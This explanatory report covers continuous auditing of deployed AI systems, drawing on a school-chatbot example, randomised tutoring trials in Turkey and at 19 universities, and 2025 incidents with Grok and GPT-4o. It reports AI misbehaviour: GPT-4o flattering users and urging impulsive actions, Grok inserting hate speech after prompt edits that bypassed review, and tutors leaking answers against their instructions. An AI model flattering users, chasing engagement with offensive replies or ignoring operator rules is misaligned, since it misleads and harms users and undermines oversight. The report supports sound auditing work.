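# Continuous auditing of deployed AI systems: prompts, policies, user training and the model together

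## What continuous auditing covers when an institution deploys AI

Continuous auditing means repeatedly checking a system while people are using it, against criteria written in advance, and keeping records that another party can inspect. Accountants developed the idea for financial transactions in the late 1980s. Researchers and standards bodies have since applied it to artificial intelligence, where the first difficulty is deciding what counts as the system. How a school's chatbot affects pupils can depend on the language model, the instructions the school writes for it, the filters on what pupils type, the rules about homework and any training the school gives its teachers.

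### The parts of a homework chatbot

Suppose a secondary school gives its pupils a chatbot for homework. The *model* is the trained language model that produces the text, and an outside company runs it. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any pupil writes to it, such as to offer hints instead of finished answers. A *filter* blocks or flags certain messages from the pupil or the model. The school's *policy* is its rules on who may use the chatbot, for which work, and what they may do with its output. *User training* is the instruction, coaching and feedback that change how teachers and pupils use the chatbot. *Reviewers* are the staff who read flagged conversations and decide what to do about them. Together, these six make up the *deployed system*.

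Different people control these parts, and each part changes at its own pace. The figures below are invented, though not outlandish.

| Part | Who controls it | Changes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs it | 3, with new versions |
| System prompt | The teacher in charge of digital learning | 6, once each half-term |
| Filter | The filtering company, plus the school's own word list | 12, monthly |
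| Policy | The head and governors | 1 |
| User training | The member of staff who organises training | 1, in September |
| Reviewers | The safeguarding lead, who draws up the rota | 3, once each term |

The prototype AI tutor described in *ELEVATE* (Stacchio, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) has a similar split. It has a talking avatar, and a school can run it on its own computers. Teachers use a separate control panel to set the lesson's aim, topic, grade level, tone and reply length. The software turns those choices into prompt templates and rules that govern every pupil's session. A teacher can therefore change the tutor's behaviour for a whole class without changing the model. The researchers measured how quickly the prototype responded, not whether pupils learned, so the study is evidence only about who holds which control.

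### From monitoring to continuous auditing

*Monitoring* means collecting and watching data from a system in use. The school monitors its chatbot if it stores the conversations and somebody looks at a graph of daily traffic. *Auditing* adds criteria, a judgement and a record. The school might decide that the chatbot may give away the full answer in at most ten of 200 randomly sampled conversations about set homework. Somebody then reads the sample, decides whether the chatbot passed, and files the decision with the evidence. *Continuous auditing* repeats the audit on a schedule and after every change to the deployed system.

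People use "audit" more loosely than that. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that it covers various methods and remains closely connected to social-science experiments that measured discrimination in housing and employment. This is why an algorithmic audit is commonly defined as a systematic assessment of an algorithm's negative impacts on the rights and interests of the people it affects. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, repeats this definition and lists the short-term validity of results among the weaknesses of current audits.

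Continuous auditing comes from accounting, where auditors traditionally worked in cycles and checked transactions after the event. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces it to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy and a 1991 paper by Vasarhelyi and Halper, who added a monitoring layer for auditors. By 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had defined it as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance during the events in question or shortly afterwards.

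Minkkinen and colleagues then combined this literature with work on auditing AI. Their main reason was that a system that complies in March may not comply in June, particularly if it learns in use, although they grant that many AI systems run on fairly static models with periodic updates. They scored some three dozen tools and frameworks on six criteria: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, criteria fixed in advance, and a link to legal requirements. Only about a fifth met five or more. The fewest met regular repetition, which is central to continuous auditing. They also limited their concept to the technical side of auditing and left open whether it should extend to an organisation's use of AI.

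*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024), a blueprint for the software that continuous auditing would need, defines an AI system more broadly, including human knowledge and organisational arrangements as well as code. It defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering specific questions. The questions came from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know how the software's average confidence changed over time. In the other, a health data platform needed to show that its consent check had run during data collection.

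The most detailed procedure so far is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), a technical specification from the European telecommunications standards body. The older ISO 19011, the general guideline for auditing management systems, lacks procedures for continuously auditing AI, as Brackmann notes in *Keeping AI in Check*. ETSI keeps the phases of an ISO 19011 audit and automates them. An organisation first lists the requirements that apply to one system, from law, standards, contracts and its own rules. It then turns each requirement into a metric, with a threshold, a method of measurement and a frequency. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the threshold and reports a status, and the next cycle shows whether any correction worked. A new model always triggers a cycle, which can also start on schedule, after an update,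 or when there are signs of a problem, such as a fall in performance.

The specification's example is an imaginary assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and might leak personal data. Its answers and logs must not contain names, email addresses or phone numbers. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data. The threshold is 0.5%, and the check runs weekly and at every deployment. In the sample report the share is 0.3%, so the assistant passes. The threshold is above zero partly because scanners raise false alarms.

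ETSI requires an AI literacy programme for staff as a condition for starting, but its list of evidence from live operation has no entry for staff training. The list includes logs, model weights, incident reports, change logs and configuration files, and a system prompt would fit under configuration files. ETSI offers the method as a way to meet the EU AI Act, although the Act itself does not require continuous auditing (a later section covers the legal duties).

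### Why the model alone is too small a unit

The case for auditing the whole deployed system starts from what an institution wants to know. A school wants to know whether its pupils learn more and whether the chatbot harms any of them. Write that outcome as

Y = f(M, S, F, P, T, R)

where the letters stand for the model, system prompt, filter, policy, training and reviewers. A test of the model on its own sets the other five at values that no school uses: typically a bare prompt, no filter, no homework rule and a researcher at the keyboard. It measures one point of the function, and the school is somewhere else.

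The parts of a deployed system interact, so an auditor cannot test them separately and add up the results. For example, when a filter flags a message about self-harm and a reviewer is on duty, help may come within minutes. At eleven at night, with nobody on the rota, the same flag brings no help, and if the filter also blocks the chatbot's reply, the pupil gets no reply at all. Testing the filter or the model alone would not reveal this difference. Prompts raise the same problem, which a maths trial in Turkish schools, discussed in the next section, examined by giving one model two sets of instructions.

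Tests of the model alone are still useful. A model that gets algebra wrong in the laboratory will very probably get it wrong in the classroom, and a school should want to know that before it signs a contract. But good results on these tests are not enough to predict how pupils will do when they use the model.

Users are the hardest part to include in a test. An ordinary algorithm audit feeds varied inputs to the software and records the outputs, so it cannot capture how people interpret those outputs or change their behaviour in response. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a *sociotechnical audit*, which also varies what the algorithm shows people and measures how their attitudes and behaviour change.

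Lam and colleagues tried this on targeted advertising, with 244 paid participants who installed a browser extension. For one week the extension recorded the advertisements each person received. The researchers then paired participants at random and showed each person their partner's advertisements for a second week. People's own advertisements did better on every measure, including interest, clicks and recognition, but their partner's advertisements did better after the week of exposure than before it. An audit of the targeting software alone could have found the first result, but it would have missed that people were getting used to the other advertisements. Advertising is very different from homework and a week is short, so the study supports only the general point that users can change too. Auditors also can't always experiment on users. Lam and colleagues give the example of judges who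 set bail with the help of an algorithm, where it would be unethical to make them rule on real defendants using several different versions.

Engineers in older industries reached a similar view through accidents. System-safety theory treats safety as a property of the whole system, so components that each pass their own tests may still fail together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They write that Boeing updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and that pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. They describe aerospace auditing as relying on independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of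 the whole system.

Their August 2026 paper is a scoping review, which maps what a body of research contains. They searched six databases in November 2024 for work on auditing AI and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They kept the 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Of these, 65.5% only proposed or outlined an audit and did not apply an existing method. The documents most often assessed technical performance (69.0%). Few assessed qualities specific to integration: 10.3% looked at whether the connections between parts were compatible, 8.6% at completeness, and 6.9% at oversight, meaning whether somebody clearly had the authority to decide. Fewer than 5% cited an established standard. More than half did not use the term "auditor" for anyone involved, and about a quarter discussed bringing in outside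 vendors. Some researchers claimed to audit more than they did. In one document, they said they were auditing systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity.

These figures cover research published in English up to late 2024. Davis and colleagues left out ISO and IEEE standards and acknowledge that they may have missed work inside industry. The ETSI specification came out too late for their search. Healthcare accounts for 34.5% of the documents, and education is not among the application areas they list. The review is therefore better evidence of a gap in method than of what any given hospital or school does.

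If the outcome depends on all six parts, an audit result holds only for the combination the auditor examined. The hypothetical school above makes 26 changes a year, so an annual audit would describe an arrangement that lasts about two weeks on average. Most of the changes will be trivial, such as adding a word to a blocklist, but nobody can be sure which ones are trivial without checking. This is the practical reason for a quick check after every change and a fuller one after large changes.

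### Where the audit stops

One objection to auditing everything is that the audit has no boundary. Homework also depends on parents, sleep, broadband and the exam timetable, and if the school's policy is part of the system, it is hard to see why these are not. Waltersdorfer and colleagues concede that tracking everything is seldom feasible, and that privacy is one reason not to try. Minkkinen and colleagues discuss a further problem with automated auditing. If software audits the chatbot, something must audit that software, and so on. They suggest keeping the auditing tools simple and transparent, which shortens this chain of audits but does not fully end it.

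One workable approach is to audit the parts that someone can change. The head can rewrite the homework policy and the vendor can replace the model, so the audit covers both. It excludes family income, though the school may still record it to compare how different groups of pupils fare. The auditor then states what the audit excludes. Wilson and colleagues did this in their 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which they limited to a single product. Davis and colleagues quote their remark that knowing what they were not auditing mattered just as much.

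The audit has to cover parts of the system controlled by people outside the institution. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, according to Davis and colleagues. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. An audit limited to the parts Belo controlled would have left out the one that failed. To address such dependence, ETSI lets each supplier publish the results of its own assessment in a form that the customer's audit can process automatically, but this helps only if the supplier agrees to do it.

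The rule tells an auditor which parts to list, but not how closely to examine each one. The approach in *AuditMAI* is more useful for deciding that. The auditor starts with the questions the audit has to answer and collects only the evidence relevant to them.

### The configuration record

To know which arrangement an audit result describes, an institution needs a *configuration record*, a dated list of the versions of model, prompt, filter, policy and training in force at a given time. It is dull to keep and hard to reconstruct afterwards. For the invented school, part of it might look like this, with a column for reviewers as well:

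| In force from | Model | Prompt | Filter | Policy | Staff trained | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 4.0 | 7 | 31 | 2026 | 41 of 60 | Two, weekdays |
| 6 October | 4.0 | 8 | 31 | 2026 | 41 of 60 | Two, weekdays |
| 20 October | 4.1 | 8 | 32 | 2026 | 55 of 60 | Two, weekdays |

If complaints jump in the week after 6 October, prompt 8 is the most likely cause, since nothing else on the list changed. If they jump after 20 October, the school can't tell from the record whether the cause was the new model, the new filter or the newly trained staff, which is a reason to stagger changes where possible. The training entry needs to include the number of people trained, or preferably their names, because a course reaches only some people. The model column is reliable only if the vendor is open about changes. A school can guard against unannounced updates by asking the chatbot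 the same questions every week and looking for a shift in the answers.

ETSI asks for many of the necessary records, including change logs, configuration files and time-stamped results that an auditor can trace to a particular assessment. But its sample report identifies the ticket assistant by one name and one version number, and a school would need seven columns in place of that single field.

### Some statistical terms

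In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people, or whole classes or clinics, to different conditions by chance. This tends to even out all other differences between the groups, so if their results differ by more than luck would produce, the condition is probably the cause. Lam and colleagues' random pairing served the related purpose of breaking the link between a person and the advertisements aimed at that person.

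Trials use different tests and marking scales, so researchers often report an *effect in standard deviations*. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If pupils with the chatbot average 63 marks, pupils without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

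A *confidence interval* shows how much chance in sampling might have affected an estimate. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated samples. For a share p in a random sample of n, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If reviewers find a defined harm in 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations, the estimate is 2% and the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. This approximation breaks down for very rare events, which require other methods. For example, finding no harm in a sample of 300 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

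ETSI's ticket assistant passed with a leak rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%, but the sample report gives no sample size. If the scanner had found three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, so the true rate could be above the limit. Elsewhere, the specification calls for organisations to quantify or document such variability, for instance with confidence intervals.

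Filters and detectors need two further measures, which people often confuse. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. When real cases are rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose that pupils send 10,000 messages in a term and ten of them show a real danger. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches nine of the ten, but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts are real, so its precision is about 8%.

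## One model, two sets of instructions: a maths trial in a Turkish school

In the autumn term of 2023, a large high school in Turkey let some of its maths classes practise with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some classes used it with a short system prompt and some with a long one, while the rest had only their books and notes. Both groups with GPT-4 scored far higher on the practice problems than the classes without it. In an exam without AI a few minutes later, the classes with the short prompt scored lower than those with only books and notes, and the classes with the long prompt did no better than them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) published the experiment as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Researchers now routinely cite it for the difference between how pupils perform with a chatbot and how they perform without it afterwards.

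### The experiment

Nearly 1,000 pupils took part, in about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between the groups. The control group used textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chat tool, GPT Base in one group and GPT Tutor in the other. The session ended with an exam, which pupils took without books or laptops. Teachers had written a practice problem to match each exam problem, and marks for both counted towards pupils' grades.

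The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups, as far as the timetable and a stock of 52 laptops allowed. They left the honours classes out of the main analysis because the school does not place pupils in them at random. Graduate students marked the papers blind, using the teachers' marking scheme.

### What differed between the two prompts

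The two tools looked identical, and pupils could not see the prompts. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts for one eleventh-grade problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

The four-sentence GPT Base prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, gave it the goal of tutoring a student through the problem, and added "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." The problem came last. A pupil who typed "what is the answer?" was therefore giving an instruction, which GPT-4 typically followed.

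The GPT Tutor prompt filled most of a page and opened with teaching rules. GPT-4 had to ask for the pupil's work so far before helping, begin with as little information as possible, and "in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution". It had to ignore requests to role-play or override these rules. If a pupil offered an answer, GPT-4 had to say whether it was right and, if the pupil had reached it without help, ask for an explanation.

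Notes by the school's teachers on this problem came after the rules. They gave the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. They also described a likely mistake, taking the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3, and how to respond to it.

The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the rule about hints. GPT Tutor also had correct solutions and a list of likely mistakes, and it lacked the line about following the student's instructions. Any of these could explain a difference between the groups.

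The printed GPT Tutor prompt also mistakenly says the lesson is about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, although the problem is geometry. The line is probably left over from another lesson and probably did no harm, but only someone who read the prompt would notice it.

### Practice marks and exam marks

The table shows the results converted to marks out of 100. Each AI group's figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades, their teachers and a few other factors.

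| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control (books and notes) | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the estimated harm. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as well as the control group in practice, but did no better than that group when they later worked without laptops.

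Practice marks were misleading because they measured the pupil and the chatbot together. A copied answer got the same mark as one the pupil had worked out. In the exam, the control group was tested under the same conditions, so the results compare pupils who were all working alone. That comparison is needed because people often do worse for a while after losing a useful tool, which doesn't by itself show that the tool harmed them.

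Pupils' own impressions were also unreliable. Bastani and colleagues surveyed them after each exam. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group. Pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but they had not. Both groups would also have given up more exam time than the control group for access to the AI, about two extra minutes with GPT Base and nearly four with GPT Tutor.

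Both tools also narrowed the spread of marks within classes during practice, but the researchers found no narrowing in the exam. A school that used homework marks as its fairness indicator would have recorded progress for its weaker pupils that the exam did not confirm.

### Copying or bad answers?

The researchers sent GPT Base the most common message from pupils, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. Most of its errors were faulty reasoning, and the rest were arithmetic mistakes.

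Wrong answers might have misled pupils, or pupils might have learned little because they copied. To find out which was more likely, the researchers compared problems GPT-4 often got wrong with problems it seldom got wrong. Pupils with GPT Base did much worse on practice problems where GPT-4's reasoning was often faulty, which is consistent with copying. If they had also learned the faulty method, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no evidence of that. GPT-4's arithmetic errors did have a slight effect on exam results, but it was too weak to count for much.

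Pupils also seem to have copied answers from GPT Base. By the fourth session, 62% of their first messages in the chat logs either asked for the answer or repeated the question. With GPT Tutor, pupils most often opened with an attempt at an answer.

In this analysis, the estimated practice gain on problems that GPT-4 always got right was 36 marks with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor. The difference in practice marks between the two tools therefore probably came mostly from the correct solutions in GPT Tutor's prompt rather than from better teaching. This evidence is weaker than the trial's main results because it compares different problems, which were not randomly assigned.

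### How firm is the 17%?

Pupils in one class share a teacher and a lesson, so their marks are not independent. The 2,848 sets of marks in the analysis come from only 44 classes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data with methods suited to so few groups. It still finds all the practice gains, but the exam results for GPT Base are less certain. The estimated drop of 5.4 marks has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a drop of 12.4 to a gain of 1.5. The exam difference between the two tools is also uncertain.

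The size of the drop also depends on how the analysis adjusts for teachers. Six of the 13 GPT Base classes had teachers with no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the teacher's effect from the tool's. Without the adjustment for teachers, the drop shrinks to 2.0 marks. The original team's preregistered analysis, a simpler comparison of averages, found a drop of 3.5 marks, or about 11%.

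All these estimates are negative, so some harm from GPT Base seems more likely than not, but the trial can't establish how much. It does establish a gap between assisted and unassisted performance. GPT Tutor added 36 marks in practice, but the reanalysis rules out an exam gain of more than about three. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the result for the safeguards as only a suggestion that better design can reduce the harm. The exam came minutes after the practice, so the trial doesn't measure what pupils remembered a month later.

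### What a test of GPT-4 alone would have found

If the school had audited only the model, the auditor would have sent GPT-4 some maths problems, checked it for offensive or dangerous output, and written one report. That report would have applied equally to both tools, because both ran on GPT-4. It would have shown that GPT-4 was right roughly half the time on these 57 problems.

The obvious recommendation would then have been to buy a more accurate model. Judging by the error analysis, this would have raised practice marks with GPT Base to about the level of GPT Tutor. It would probably not have raised exam marks, since pupils with GPT Base showed no exam gain even on the problems GPT-4 always got right, so the school would have spent money on improving a misleading figure. This matters more now than it did in 2023, because current models seldom fail on school maths. That makes the teachers'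 worked solutions less necessary, but it also lets pupils copy correct answers more reliably.

An auditor testing the model and prompt together could have told the tools apart in an afternoon by typing "what is the answer?" into each one. Such a check is necessary because, as *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) explains, natural-language instructions largely determine how these tutors teach, whereas older tutoring software had an explicit model of teaching built in. Dickey (2026) argues in *Instructional Governance by Design* that educators should judge a tool by the learning activity it creates as well as by the quality of its output. This position paper gives design examples, mostly from computing courses, but doesn't test whether tools chosen this way teach better. The Turkish trial supports the argument better than anything in the paper does.

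### Does the gap appear elsewhere?

A plain chatbot does not always leave people worse off. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All the students then took a test without AI. The group with AI access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher that day and 0.21 higher a week later.

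How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most students who used it worked alongside it, mainly by asking for explanations, but a handful had it do the work for them. The essays this handful wrote with the chatbot were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were very few of these students and they chose to work that way.

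Experiments that assign people a way of using AI are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, each of which steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering people away from ready-made answers raised later scores, usually by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance persuaded students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not rise. An auditor who looked only at the chatbot's logs could have mistaken that change in use for better learning.

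Other evidence is less favourable to unrestricted use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints or answers, and then lost access for some problems. Using it made them less persistent and worse at solving problems alone. However, their pay did not depend on getting the problems right, so they had less reason to learn than a pupil with an exam ahead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform and reports that users studied for less time and knew less. These users were not assigned to use AI, so the study infers its effect from which problems a chatbot could easily answer and whether anyone was supervising.

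*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 causal studies in November, up from 20 in March, but warned school leaders against generalising from them.

This suggests two checks for a school. The quick one is to sample conversations and count how many times the chatbot gives away the answer, as described earlier. England's school standards, covered in a later section, also limit full answers. The count measures only behaviour, so the slower check is to test students without AI to measure their learning. One school will rarely have enough classes to detect a modest effect on such a test, given that the 44 classes in Turkey were too few to settle the question. It will need to pool results with other schools or rely on larger trials.

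### Tools that instructors built, at 19 universities

The largest of these trials appeared in November 2026. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, with technical help, and to revise them as they went along, instead of supplying a standard chatbot. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, were also on this team.

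The trial ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, in applied science and maths courses such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. It involved 42 instructors, 55 classes and 7,200 students. Each instructor submitted a design and chose the outcome measures before learning when the class would start using its tools. Simply allowing ChatGPT for homework did not qualify as a design. The researchers then randomly assigned classes, within groups of similar courses, to introduce their tools at once or wait at least one term.

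The instructors came up with 33 kinds of tool. Many were coaches that asked questions and withheld the answer, or tutors for exam practice. Some instructors had students interview chatbots playing clients, or defend a recommendation to a chatbot playing a demanding executive. A typical class combined about three teaching functions, so the treatment was varied.

The tools did not always follow the rules written for them. One instructor said, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details". Another tested a set of tools and found their answers too inaccurate, but ran out of time to fix the tools and never released them. About a third of the 25 instructors interviewed described similar technical problems or continuing adjustments. Some read the chat logs to see where students were getting stuck, which is close to the monitoring that a continuous audit would need.

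To estimate the effect, the researchers compared each class with its own earlier terms. If exam marks rise by five in a class with a new tool and by two in a similar class without one, the estimated effect is three. This removes lasting differences between courses and instructors, along with any trend that affects both groups. The results, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Student-level estimate (95% interval) | Class-level estimate (95% interval) |
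|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Engagement | −0.07 (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.10) |

The student-level analysis uses individual marks, mostly from students who agreed to share them, while the class-level analysis uses summary figures for everyone enrolled. A gain of about 0.3 is large for education; Li and colleagues cite a review of school experiments in which the median was 0.10. But the intervals are wide, with lower ends close to zero. The trial detected no change in engagement or satisfaction, though a moderate rise or fall in either would fit the data.

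### Which exams counted

The learning results come only from what the researchers call AI-proof assessments, which are exams where the university had a verifiable way to stop students from using AI while they sat them. An honour code or a ban in the syllabus was not enough. In practice, these were supervised in-person exams, mostly on paper, with the rest on computers that staff had locked down or monitored closely.

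Practice marks in Turkey were misleading for the same reason. When a student can consult a chatbot during an exam, the mark partly reflects the chatbot's ability. If students in one group do this more than students in the other, differences in access to AI will be mistaken for differences in learning.

Ten class-terms (one class in one term) failed the rule, and the researchers dropped their 869 enrolments from the learning analysis. They had not registered the rule in advance because they hadn't foreseen that students would be able to use AI in the exams. The rule is sensible, and an auditor should adopt it, but a choice made partway through a study deserves more suspicion than one made at the start, particularly when the intervals come so close to zero. Another 13 class-terms dropped out for other reasons, mainly a new instructor or a major change to the course. That left 44 of the original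 67, with 4,768 students.

The rule is a burden on institutions that want to check learning often, because supervised exams take up staff and teaching time, and they suit some subjects better than others. A school could keep the exams short by copying the Turkish design, in which each closed-book question matches a problem that pupils have practised. It would also want to ask some questions weeks later, which the trial did not do for either GPT Base or GPT Tutor.

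### What the university trial cannot separate

The trial compared courses that had an instructor's tool with courses that did not yet have one. No class was assigned a generic chatbot, though students in the waiting group could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. The result is therefore not evidence that a careful prompt works better than a plain one, which was the question in Turkey.

The trial also doesn't show how much the support for instructors contributed. Both groups could attend online meetings every two months and use a tutorial, sample prompts and a platform for building tools. There were also two in-person workshops, the second in July 2026, after the last semester of data. Since both groups had this help, it cannot by itself explain the gap between them. But every tool in the trial came from an instructor who had access to the help. The same prompts might be less effective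 if a university simply handed them out, and instructors without help might build worse tools. Instructors who have spent weeks on a chatbot may also mention it in lectures, read its logs and explain things differently, and the 0.32 includes any effect of this.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students whose parents had not been to university. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this with another study, in which a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling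 middle-school pupils.

Li and colleagues think the difference comes from who designs the tool, because their instructors built for classes they knew, while other trials imposed a tool from above. They may well be right, but the Maryland trial also covered different courses and measured final grades, which usually include coursework, while the 19-university trial counted only supervised exams.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a trial with more groups, all using the same model. Some classes would get a plain chatbot, some a chatbot with only the rule about hints, and some a chatbot with both the rule and teachers' notes. Half of the instructors in each group would receive training and support. The trial could also test human supervision of the chatbot's messages, which a later section covers. To detect effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, it would need many more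 than 44 classes.

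## Changes to a live chatbot: Grok and GPT-4o in 2025

Companies that run public chatbots rewrite prompts and retrain models while people are using them, often without announcing it, whereas the researchers in Turkey wrote their prompts before any pupil used them. In 2025 two companies had to withdraw such changes within days, and both published accounts of what went wrong. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced offensive replies from Grok to the chatbot's instructions, and OpenAI traced flattery in ChatGPT to a retrained model.

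### Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, which xAI owns. On 14 May 2025 it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and of an anti-apartheid song. In a story that Newsday carried, Golbeck, a University of Maryland professor, said that it hardly mattered what people typed.

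According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but did not name them or disclose the wording of the change. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

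xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. In that case, PolitiFact reports, users discovered that somebody had manipulated Grok's answers about spreaders of misinformation so that they would not name Musk.

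In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm on 8 July. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

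To find the lines at fault, xAI used *ablation*, which means removing parts of a prompt and seeing how the output changes. It blamed three:

- "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect it in the reply
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging"

xAI said these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its other values and match whatever had already appeared in a thread, including hate speech. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the second would look harmless in most customer-service prompts. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

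xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, but this had not exposed the problem. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of the published prompts. The history did contain a different edit, made in the days before the outburst. Fortune (2025) reported that this edit told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* ties the Hitler replies to this public edit, whereas xAI blames the old lines. The two changes came too close together for their timing to show which one caused the replies, and only xAI could rerun the complete instructions. Under either explanation, the published prompt was not a full record of what the model received.

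The effects also continued after the withdrawal. A week later, xAI found that when users asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web, came across the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said it fixed this by editing the prompt again.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

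By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

The problem came from training. The model wrote responses, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

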